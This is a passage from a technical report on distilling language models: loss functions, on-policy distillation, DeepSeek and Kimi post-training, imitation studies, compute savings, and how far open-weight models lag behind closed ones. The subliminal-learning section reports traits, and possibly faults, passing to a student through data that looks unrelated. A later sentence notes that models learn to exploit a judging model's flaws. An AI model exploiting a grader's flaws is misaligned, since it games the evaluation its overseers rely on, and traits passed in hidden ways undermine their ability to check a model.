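The temperature changes how much each of those numbers counts. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the student's become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The divergence falls to 0.025, and multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ brings it back up to 0.098.

Not every team uses the whole list. The engineers of a small model for engineering tasks, described in *Micius-Flash* (2026), keep the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and lump the rest together as a single "tail". The same trick in the three-token example, keeping only A and lumping B with C, gives

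$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082,$$

which is nearly all of the 0.085. A short list of probabilities can therefore be worth almost as much as the full one.

### When the student writes its own text

In the loss for text alone, the preceding tokens $y_{<t}$ are always the teacher's. In use, the student continues its own text, which sooner or later contains something the teacher would not have written. If such a slip happens once in a thousand tokens, about three in four 300-token answers will have none, but almost every 10,000-token reasoning trace will have at least one. After a slip, the student is continuing a kind of passage its training didn't cover, so its next tokens are less reliable and further slips become more likely. It has trained on many correct solutions, but none that makes the student's own kind of mistake and then recovers.

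*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, compares learning from a teacher's text to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. In reinforcement learning, the student plays its own games but finds out only whether it won.

On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on every token it writes. The study illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The larger teacher penalised the tokens that began each error in the student's reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text. A grader that saw only the final answer would have marked it wrong without identifying the earlier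 errors.

The reverse KL also suits a small student. Suppose the student in the three-token example drops C and assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Its forward KL is infinite because the teacher sometimes writes C and the student never does, but its reverse KL is only 0.12. Under the reverse KL, a small model can drop some of the teacher's options, as long as it writes only what the teacher might have written.

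This method requires the teacher to score each token of a text the student wrote. With the teacher's weights, this takes one pass through the model and less compute than having the teacher write a text. The APIs that report any probabilities generally report them only for the model's own output. Someone without the weights can put the student's attempt in a prompt and ask the teacher for a grade or a correction, but a grade is only a few tokens for the whole attempt, not a score for each token.

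Outsiders can also get better text from the teacher. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) prompts a teacher for a brief solution and then for expansions of it, to get usable intermediate steps without seeing the hidden reasoning. These steps still follow the teacher's approach to the problem.

### What on-policy distillation gains and costs

Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, proposed generalised knowledge distillation, in which a setting called $\lambda$ fixes the share of training text that the student generates. One experiment used two copies of Google's FLAN-T5 Large on school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on the problems, raising its score to 20.5%, and used it as the teacher for the other, which started at 14.4%. The distilled students outscored the teacher, and the version trained only on text it had generated itself scored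 highest. The model is weak and the scores are low, so the ranking of the methods matters more than the numbers.

Alibaba reported much larger gains for Qwen3, its open-weight model family. The figures below, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes from Alibaba's technical report, are for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Training | Score on AIME 2024 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from text | 55.0% | Not reported |
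| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab then tried to reproduce this with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model as the student. Training on 400,000 prompts with answers from another Alibaba model brought the student to 60%, and on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the developer also had to generate the teacher's text.

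The 2 million figure is extrapolated from a trend, and the ten-point gain amounts to three problems. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service it used, so it has an interest in the result. According to a footnote, the teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, which did slightly better than the 32-billion-weight model used in the cost comparison.

These experiments still began with text distillation. A student can only learn from scores on text it sometimes writes, and a base model may never write a passage that resembles the teacher's reasoning. Ordinary training on the teacher's text enables the student to write such passages, and training on the scores then improves them.

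None of these costs includes making the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation took fewer than 10 steps and 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning. The lab's explanation is that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a strategy that works, and that passing on a known strategy takes little compute. A company that can score its student's text with a strong teacher skips the search that the teacher's maker had to do.

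Anyone who has downloaded a model can also use it as a teacher for an altered copy of itself. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B partly on the company's internal documents. The model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

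### DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and their teachers

DeepSeek made on-policy distillation a central part of post-training for V4. Previously it had trained one model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, it dropped that stage entirely. It now trains specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one field, and distils more than ten of them into a single student with the loss

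$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $N$ is the number of specialists, $\pi_\theta$ is the student with weights $\theta$, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ sets how much that specialist counts, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the reverse KL. In effect, the mathematics specialist scores the student's mathematics and the programming specialist its code.

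Most earlier projects used a shortcut. The student writes one token, the teacher returns its probability for that token alone, and the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities serves as a reward. In the three-token example, $\ln(q/p)$ is −0.34 when the student writes A, 0.41 for B and 0.69 for C. Its average over the tokens the student writes is the reverse KL, 0.092. DeepSeek found that this shortcut made training noisy and often unstable, and compared the full lists of probabilities instead.

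That created a storage problem, since more than ten teachers each produce about 128,000 numbers per token. DeepSeek instead saves each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the full list from it when needed. For a model with V4-Pro's dimensions, this state is 7,168 numbers per token, about 18 times fewer. DeepSeek also keeps the teachers' weights in shared storage and loads them on demand. All of this requires the weights, because closed APIs don't return internal states.

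DeepSeek says that this way of combining specialists avoids the loss of ability that merging their weights or mixed reinforcement learning usually causes. *MOPD* tested the method on an open-weight Qwen3 model, and the results support this. The distilled model beat both of those alternatives and two others, and kept nearly all of each teacher's ability.

Kimi K3's teachers were all Moonshot's own models. According to ArXivIQ's summary of the Kimi K3 report, the student was trained with a reward on its output, calculated from the matching teacher and capped so that a few extreme values can't dominate. This looks like the one-number shortcut with a cap to limit the noise that DeepSeek encountered.

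*Motif 3* (2026) reports using the same shortcut, taking one number per token from seven specialists even though full lists were available. The only direct comparison among these projects, in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), favours longer lists. Its model, which has 0.8 billion weights and reads text in images, learned more from matching several candidate tokens at each position than from the reward on a single one. A very small student may need the extra detail most, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3.

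Researchers also disagree about which KL to use when the student generates the training text. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), the reverse KL stayed stable, but with the forward KL the student's score on AIME 2024 began to fall sharply after about 50 steps, dropped towards zero and never recovered. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that the forward KL gave higher scores on science questions at most checkpoints. But its forward version compared many candidate tokens, while its reverse version used a sampled estimate, so the number of tokens may explain the difference better than the direction of the KL.

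On-policy distillation also needs more than a strong teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the teacher and student need compatible ways of working through a problem, and that the teacher has to offer abilities the student hasn't already met in training. The first condition may be why an 8-billion-weight teacher worked better for Thinking Machines than a 32-billion-weight one. Text distillation has a similar problem. Interconnects mentions many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse.

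The teachers in all these projects were either the developer's own models or open-weight models, so the gains are poor evidence of what a company can take from a closed rival. A company could still train a specialist on a closed model's text, improve it with reinforcement learning, and then use it as a teacher, because the company can see all of the specialist's probabilities. On-policy distillation would then help pass on what the specialist learned, even though the closed model had contributed only text.

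### When distilling beats training directly

A developer could also skip distillation and spend the same compute training the small model on human text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of experiments to find formulas that predict a student's performance from the compute budget and how the developer divides it between teacher and student.

The answer depends mainly on who pays for the teacher. If $n$ students share a teacher, the cost per student is

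$$\frac{C_{\text{teacher}}}{n} + C_{\text{scoring}} + C_{\text{student}},$$

where $C_{\text{teacher}}$ is the cost of training the teacher, $C_{\text{scoring}}$ the cost of running it over one student's training data, and $C_{\text{student}}$ the cost of training that student. Say the teacher costs ten times as much to train as a student. With one student the teacher adds ten units to the bill, and with a hundred students it adds a tenth of a unit to each. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that a developer who needs only one student and has no teacher should skip distillation and train the student directly. If the teacher already exists, or many students will share it, distillation wins up to a certain compute budget. Beyond that budget, direct training is better again. The crossover point rises predictably with the size of the student.

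Releasing a model's weights gives every other developer a teacher they didn't have to train. The advantage is largest for companies with modest budgets and fades for those that can train a student for a very long time. The scaling laws cover pretraining, so they don't show the point at which this advantage disappears in the short, targeted distillation that companies do afterwards.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

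In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also learn traits that the teacher's text never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers and asked for its favourite animal. The student sometimes answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

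The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the researchers also found it in an open-weight Qwen model. Another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models. It mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but they reportedly started from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why. Suppose the teacher and student start from identical weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$ and gives it the trait. Now train the student to match the teacher's output on some input, which can be anything. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each weight. To a first approximation, the teacher's output differs from the student's by $J\Delta$, so a small step to close the gap changes the student's weights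 by

$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change $\Delta$, and it moves partly along $\Delta$ unless that change has no effect on the output for the given input. Moving along $\Delta$ lowered the teacher's loss on the trait, so $s$ lowers it for the student too. The argument doesn't depend on the input's topic, but it does require the student to start from the teacher's original weights. Otherwise, the gap between the two outputs reflects every difference between the models.

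The theorem covers one small step and exact matching of outputs. The language models were trained on sampled text for many steps, and in the cat experiment the trait came from an instruction, which changes no weights. So the proof makes the result less mysterious but doesn't strictly cover it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. It argues that in open-weight models the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. If so, the effect is less of a concern for a company that retrains all of a model's weights. The paper can't determine whether LoRA also explains the effect in OpenAI's models, where it was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works.

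A company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers faces little risk from this channel, though its model still learns whatever is explicit in the answers. Companies that build on the same released weights are more exposed because their models share a starting point. If one of them trains on another's outputs, its model may pick up a preference or a fault that no inspection of the text would reveal, especially if it uses LoRA. The same applies to a developer that distils specialists into a student from the same base, although there the transfer may also help, since the developer wants the student to become like its teachers.

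### What each level of access permits

Even the teacher's full weights don't show which of its habits came from reinforcement learning. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) found that distilling a large model into a smaller one works better if the developer also uses the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as a reference. This takes more computing, and the teacher's owner must have kept or published both versions.

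| Access to the teacher | Training it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Cross-entropy on the answers; grades and corrections for the student's attempts | The working and all probabilities |
| Answers with reasoning traces | Cross-entropy on the working as well | All probabilities |
| A few probabilities for each token the teacher writes | An approximate forward KL on the teacher's text | Scores for the student's text |
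| The teacher's probability for each token of any submitted text | On-policy distillation with one number per token | Most of the alternatives to each token; internal states |
| The weights | Forward or reverse KL over the full vocabulary, on any text; further training of the teacher; a student that starts from the teacher's own weights | A clean view of what reinforcement learning added |
| The weights, plus those from before reinforcement learning | Distillation that targets what reinforcement learning added | The data and code that produced the teacher |

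## How close does a student come to its teacher?

The best evidence of how much a student can learn from its teacher's text alone comes from experiments in which researchers knew both models and gave them the same tests. An influential 2023 study found that students mostly picked up their teacher's style. Reasoning models have since given students much more to learn from.

### Imitating ChatGPT

After Alpaca, several groups announced small open models that they claimed were almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which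 model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers then ran standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving. The imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Starting model | No imitation | Trained on varied ChatGPT conversations | Trained on questions like those in the test |
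|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The raters had responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so only 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but got everything wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge were unlikely to notice the errors.

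Imitation did work on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on them cut the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT from eleven points to four. They concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. But their student models were weak, and their data contained ordinary chat answers without long reasoning traces.

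### The R1 distillations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a much more successful attempt. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the same 800,000 or so examples it had used for R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, which is 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. The students trained only on the text, with no reinforcement learning.

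The table gives the results for the four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. MATH is a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA has 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, final version | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| R1, the earlier version that wrote the traces | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
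| Student, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The students trained on reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1. The 32B student finished 1.4 points behind that version on AIME, which is less than one problem out of 30, and 8.6 points behind it on GPQA. People usually compare the students with the final R1, which puts the 32B student seven points behind on AIME.

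Scores fall quickly below 14 billion weights. DeepSeek built the 7B and 1.5B students on versions of Qwen2.5 already specialised in mathematics, so the fall might have been steeper if all the students had started from the same kind of model.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on the 32B base model without a teacher, for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled student scored higher on every test, by 25 points on AIME. Distillation also took far less computing time. Training R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone, from its base model took 101,000 chip-hours, while creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. Early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights produced no meaningful gain on AIME, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A later attempt on a 7B mathematics model reached 22.3%,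 still far below the distilled 7B student's score.

### A thousand traces, and the choice of teacher

A strong student may need very few examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, sent 59,029 questions to a Gemini model whose reasoning traces Google showed to users at the time. They kept 1,000 examples, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned a 32B Qwen2.5 model on them in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning made it continue and raised its score to 56.7%, compared with Gemini's 60.0%.

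Training on all 59,000 examples took 56 times as much compute as training on the selected thousand, but the student solved only about one more AIME problem. Training on a random thousand gave much worse results than training on the selected thousand. A model grader judged only 53.6% of the selected solutions correct, so the student seems to have learned how to work through problems more than particular answers.

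A week later the team had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training. Without the "Wait" trick, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. On AIME 2025, which was held after R1's release, it rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of seven problems out of 30. The team also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and got worse results than with R1, but did not publish the figures.

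A model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, each of which changed one step in preparing the data, such as the choice of teacher, then produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen model on them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on the benchmarks the researchers were targeting. One possible reason is that QwQ and the student came from the same model family. Teachers' reasoning traces also differ in style. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as concise and those of R1 as more detailed.

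Guha and colleagues then used QwQ to produce 1.2 million examples. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on them, averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's own 7B distillation. The two started from different Qwen2.5 models, but a gap this large suggests that DeepSeek's students were far from the best performance possible for their size.

In a controlled experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on traces from three closed commercial models. The student's scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, are averages over three runs.

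| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Traces added about 50 points to the student's scores on school problems, but on competition problems they added at most five points beyond training on answers alone. All three teachers were far stronger than the student, so the difference between the two kinds of problem probably comes from the student. The near-zero starting scores suggest that, before training, the student often failed to give answers in a format the software could mark. If so, part of the gain on school problems came from learning the format.

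### Why the starting model sets a limit

A reasoning trace shows habits that apply to almost any problem, such as trying small cases, checking a result and going back after a mistake, so each trace in a set of 1,000 gives the student practice in them. But a trace contains only the facts its problem needs. If one question in 100,000 calls for a certain fact, a set of 1,000 examples has about a 1% chance of including it. A student can learn a narrow skill easily because a developer can cover it with examples, but matching the teacher's breadth would take data on roughly the scale of pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues had about a thousand times less data than that.

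The student's size also matters. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The 32B student therefore does nearly as much calculation per token as R1, but has about a twentieth as many weights to store knowledge in. This would explain why it nearly matched R1 on AIME but fell well short on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. The smallest student's results differ even more between the two tests. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but scored 33.8% on GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing would give about 25%.

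Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student could already reason after pretraining and that the thousand traces only activated the ability. This is plausible, since DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI models among the web pages it used to pretrain R1's base model. Other developers' base models have probably learned from similar pages, so a student that appears to learn reasoning from a few hours of fine-tuning may have already encountered much of it during pretraining.

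Examples can do harm if they contain facts the student hasn't learned. Gudibande and colleagues warn that such examples train the student to guess, because it learns to produce confident statements it has no basis for. In Guha and colleagues' comparison of 7B models, reasoning training more than doubled the average score but did not improve results on the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge. OpenThinker3 scored 10.2%, while a model with no reasoning training scored 12.7%.

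### How benchmarks flatter a student

The developers of these students knew which benchmarks the models would be tested on. Guha and colleagues chose each step of their recipe by its effect on eight benchmarks, though they held back four others until the end. The question pool for s1 included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. Both practices are legitimate, and both teams removed questions that closely matched the test. But a student trained with particular benchmarks in mind will look closer to its teacher on those benchmarks than on other tasks.

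Some tests are also too easy to show the full gap between student and teacher. DeepSeek's 7B student was 4.5 points behind the final R1 on MATH but 24 points behind on the harder AIME.

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. DeepSeek reports 72.6% for its 32B student on AIME 2024, while the later comparison in *s1* lists 58.3%. For the 7B student on GPQA, DeepSeek reports 49.1% and Guha and colleagues report 33.2%. Differences in prompts and settings can account for some of this. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that tiny numerical differences between runs could grow over a long trace and lead to a different answer. On AIME 2025, *s1* lists 70.0% for R1 and 49.6% for its 32B student. That gap of about 20 points is much larger than the seven-point gap in DeepSeek's own results for AIME 2024.

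### How much compute does distillation save?

The best-known estimate is in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay that the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. Based on three pieces of evidence, it tentatively concludes that a company can get several times more out of its compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, while keeping most of that model's ability across a broad range of tasks.

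The first case is the R1 distillations. On GPQA, a Qwen2.5 student matched the scores of models pretrained with several times more compute, and on MATH the gap in compute was a factor of a hundred or more. The essay's author found it suspicious that the gap varied so much between tests and did not want to rely on the result. According to a note in the essay, these students learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The result is therefore more relevant to a company without the teacher's weights than the essay suggests.

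The second example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so the essay treats a factor of six as an upper bound on the token savings from distillation.

The third piece of evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models. They run so fast that they probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. This is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes and human preferences also made the 2023 imitations look as good as ChatGPT. Epoch AI acknowledges that mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

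Another caveat in the essay is that Olmo 3 saved tokens and the mini models saved weights, and it isn't clear how either saving translates into compute. According to the essay, the saving is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), a paper on a Swiss family of open models, reports that distilling small models from an 8B teacher took 2 to 10 times less compute than pretraining comparable models from scratch. The 1.5B student, for example, took a seventh of the compute used for SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model of similar size. The method uses the teacher's probabilities, so a company with only the teacher's text could not copy it. The figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which was far more than any student took.

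The answer depends heavily on what the bill includes. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides it into running the teacher and training the student. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations for each weight in use and training on it takes about 6. For DeepSeek's 32B student, with 4.3 billion tokens and three passes over the data, this gives

$$\underbrace{2 \times 37\text{bn} \times 4.3\text{bn}}_{\text{teacher}} + \underbrace{3 \times 6 \times 32\text{bn} \times 4.3\text{bn}}_{\text{student}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{21}.$$

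Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, some 1,400 times the figure for the student. But this comparison omits discarded attempts, the experiments needed to find a good recipe and, above all, the student's pretraining. A company that downloads its base model avoids that pretraining but has to accept the model's limits. For a company that pretrains its own, a several-fold saving is more plausible.

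### Can distillation replace reinforcement learning?

The argument that it can't, which a post in Interconnects makes and Epoch AI repeats, is that the best models now need reinforcement learning on a large scale, in which the student has to make its own attempts. The mathematics shows why. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the student writes attempt $y$, and $R(y)$ the reward for it. Training moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward:

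$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log q(y)\big].$$

The average is over attempts the student would write. To use a teacher's attempts instead, the developer would have to multiply each one by $q(y)/p(y)$, where $q$ is the student's probability and $p$ is the teacher's. If the student gives each token 1% less probability than the teacher does, the factor over a trace of 10,000 tokens is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or roughly $10^{-44}$, so the attempt has almost no effect on the average. The remaining options are ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text or, if the developer has the teacher's probabilities, on-policy distillation.

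The attempts take a lot of computation. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million of them over 10,400 steps, with a limit of 65,536 tokens each in the later part of the run.

A teacher can make reinforcement learning much more productive by giving the student a better start. DeepSeek's method samples 16 attempts at each question and rewards each one relative to the group average. If all 16 fail, they score the same and the student learns nothing from their answers. When a student solves a question 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 15%. If training on a teacher's traces first raises the success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 81%, so over five times as many questions are useful. This may be why reinforcement learning failed on DeepSeek's smallest models while distillation worked.

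Two other teams ran reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's 7B distilled student. In the comparison by Guha and colleagues, this raised its average score from 42.9% to 52.9% for one team and 51.6% for the other. OpenThinker3 reached 55.3% without reinforcement learning of its own, because its teacher had already been trained that way. At this size, better training examples helped as much as adding reinforcement learning.

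Models can also supply the tasks and the grading, as they did for Kimi K2. DeepSeek had 7,655 competition programming problems but not the official test cases, so one of its older models wrote programs to generate test cases, and DeepSeek used people's correct and incorrect solutions to select the reliable ones. When a simple rule couldn't check an answer, another DeepSeek model judged it against a reference. Any strong model available through an API could do either job.

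A developer who has the teacher's weights can also use the teacher during the student's reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) did this with a 4B student and an 8B teacher. Each update needed as many passes through a model as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The student learned the teacher's shorter style of reasoning, so after an initial period each step took less time than without a teacher.

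The claim that reinforcement learning can't be copied is therefore true of the process, but much of the result can be copied. Training on R1's traces taught a 32B model most of what R1 had learned about competition mathematics, and it did far better than the same model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The claim is stronger for long, slow tasks. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took so long. A company that buys traces of such work gets demonstrations, but it still has to build the software environments and run its own model in them to find out where it fails.

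### When a student passes its teacher

A student that only copies its teacher is roughly limited to the teacher's ability, as Gudibande and colleagues thought, but a developer can get past this limit by adding information the teacher's text doesn't contain.

One way for a student to surpass its teacher is to keep only the teacher's correct attempts for training, since these are better than the teacher's average. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a student trained from the same base model as its teacher, on filtered traces and other examples, scored 78.1% on AIME, against the teacher's 74.0%. The student also scored a point higher on LiveCodeBench, but it scored half a point lower on MATH and only 24.9%, against the teacher's 28.2%, on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where filtering for correct reasoning offered little help.

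A student can also surpass its teacher through further reinforcement learning, a better base model, or a combination of teachers that are strong in different fields. If Interconnects is right about Claude Sonnet and Opus, good data and quick iteration can be enough.

Checking and reinforcement learning both require telling good work from bad, which is harder outside mathematics and programming. For writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek relied on examples that people had written or checked. It stopped reinforcement learning on these tasks after a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer against another model's judgement learns to exploit flaws in that judgement.

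## Can rivals catch up while the leaders keep their weights closed?

Rivals have come close to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without access to the weights of those companies' best models. On most measures since early 2025, the best downloadable models have matched what the closed leaders could do three to ten months earlier. People disagree about how the rivals got so close, and especially about how much training on the leaders' outputs helped.

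### How far behind the best open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, so the index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. This allows the index to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

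The lag is the time between the releases of models with similar scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released thirteen days before K2.6, scores 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0, which puts GLM-5.1 eight months behind. A difference of less than two points between the two Chinese models therefore changes the lag by about three months. Epoch AI's error range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and the much newer GPT-5.5. An average over several months is steadier than these single figures, but the change from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months may still mean very little.

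A lag in months also differs from the distance to the frontier. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another example from a different index. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the leaders were where the open models are now, not how long the open models will take to reach Fable.

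*How far behind are open models?* measured the lag separately on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't read. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was smallest around then and has grown since. It is nearly twice as long on the private benchmarks as on the public ones.

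The likely reason is that developers of open models train on benchmark questions, either by failing to filter them out or by practising on similar ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also thinks that Chinese companies approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look closer to the leaders than they are. But some of the difference may come from the testing. To protect private questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be slightly worse than the original. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and any effect of that access would favour closed models. The analysis's guess is still that the gap in real work is larger than on any benchmark, because the big closed developers have more customers to learn from.

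Hacking ability has had the most careful tests because governments worry about it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. It reports that open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, has newer estimates for hacking and for reasoning about furniture assembly.

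| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| UK AISI's hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

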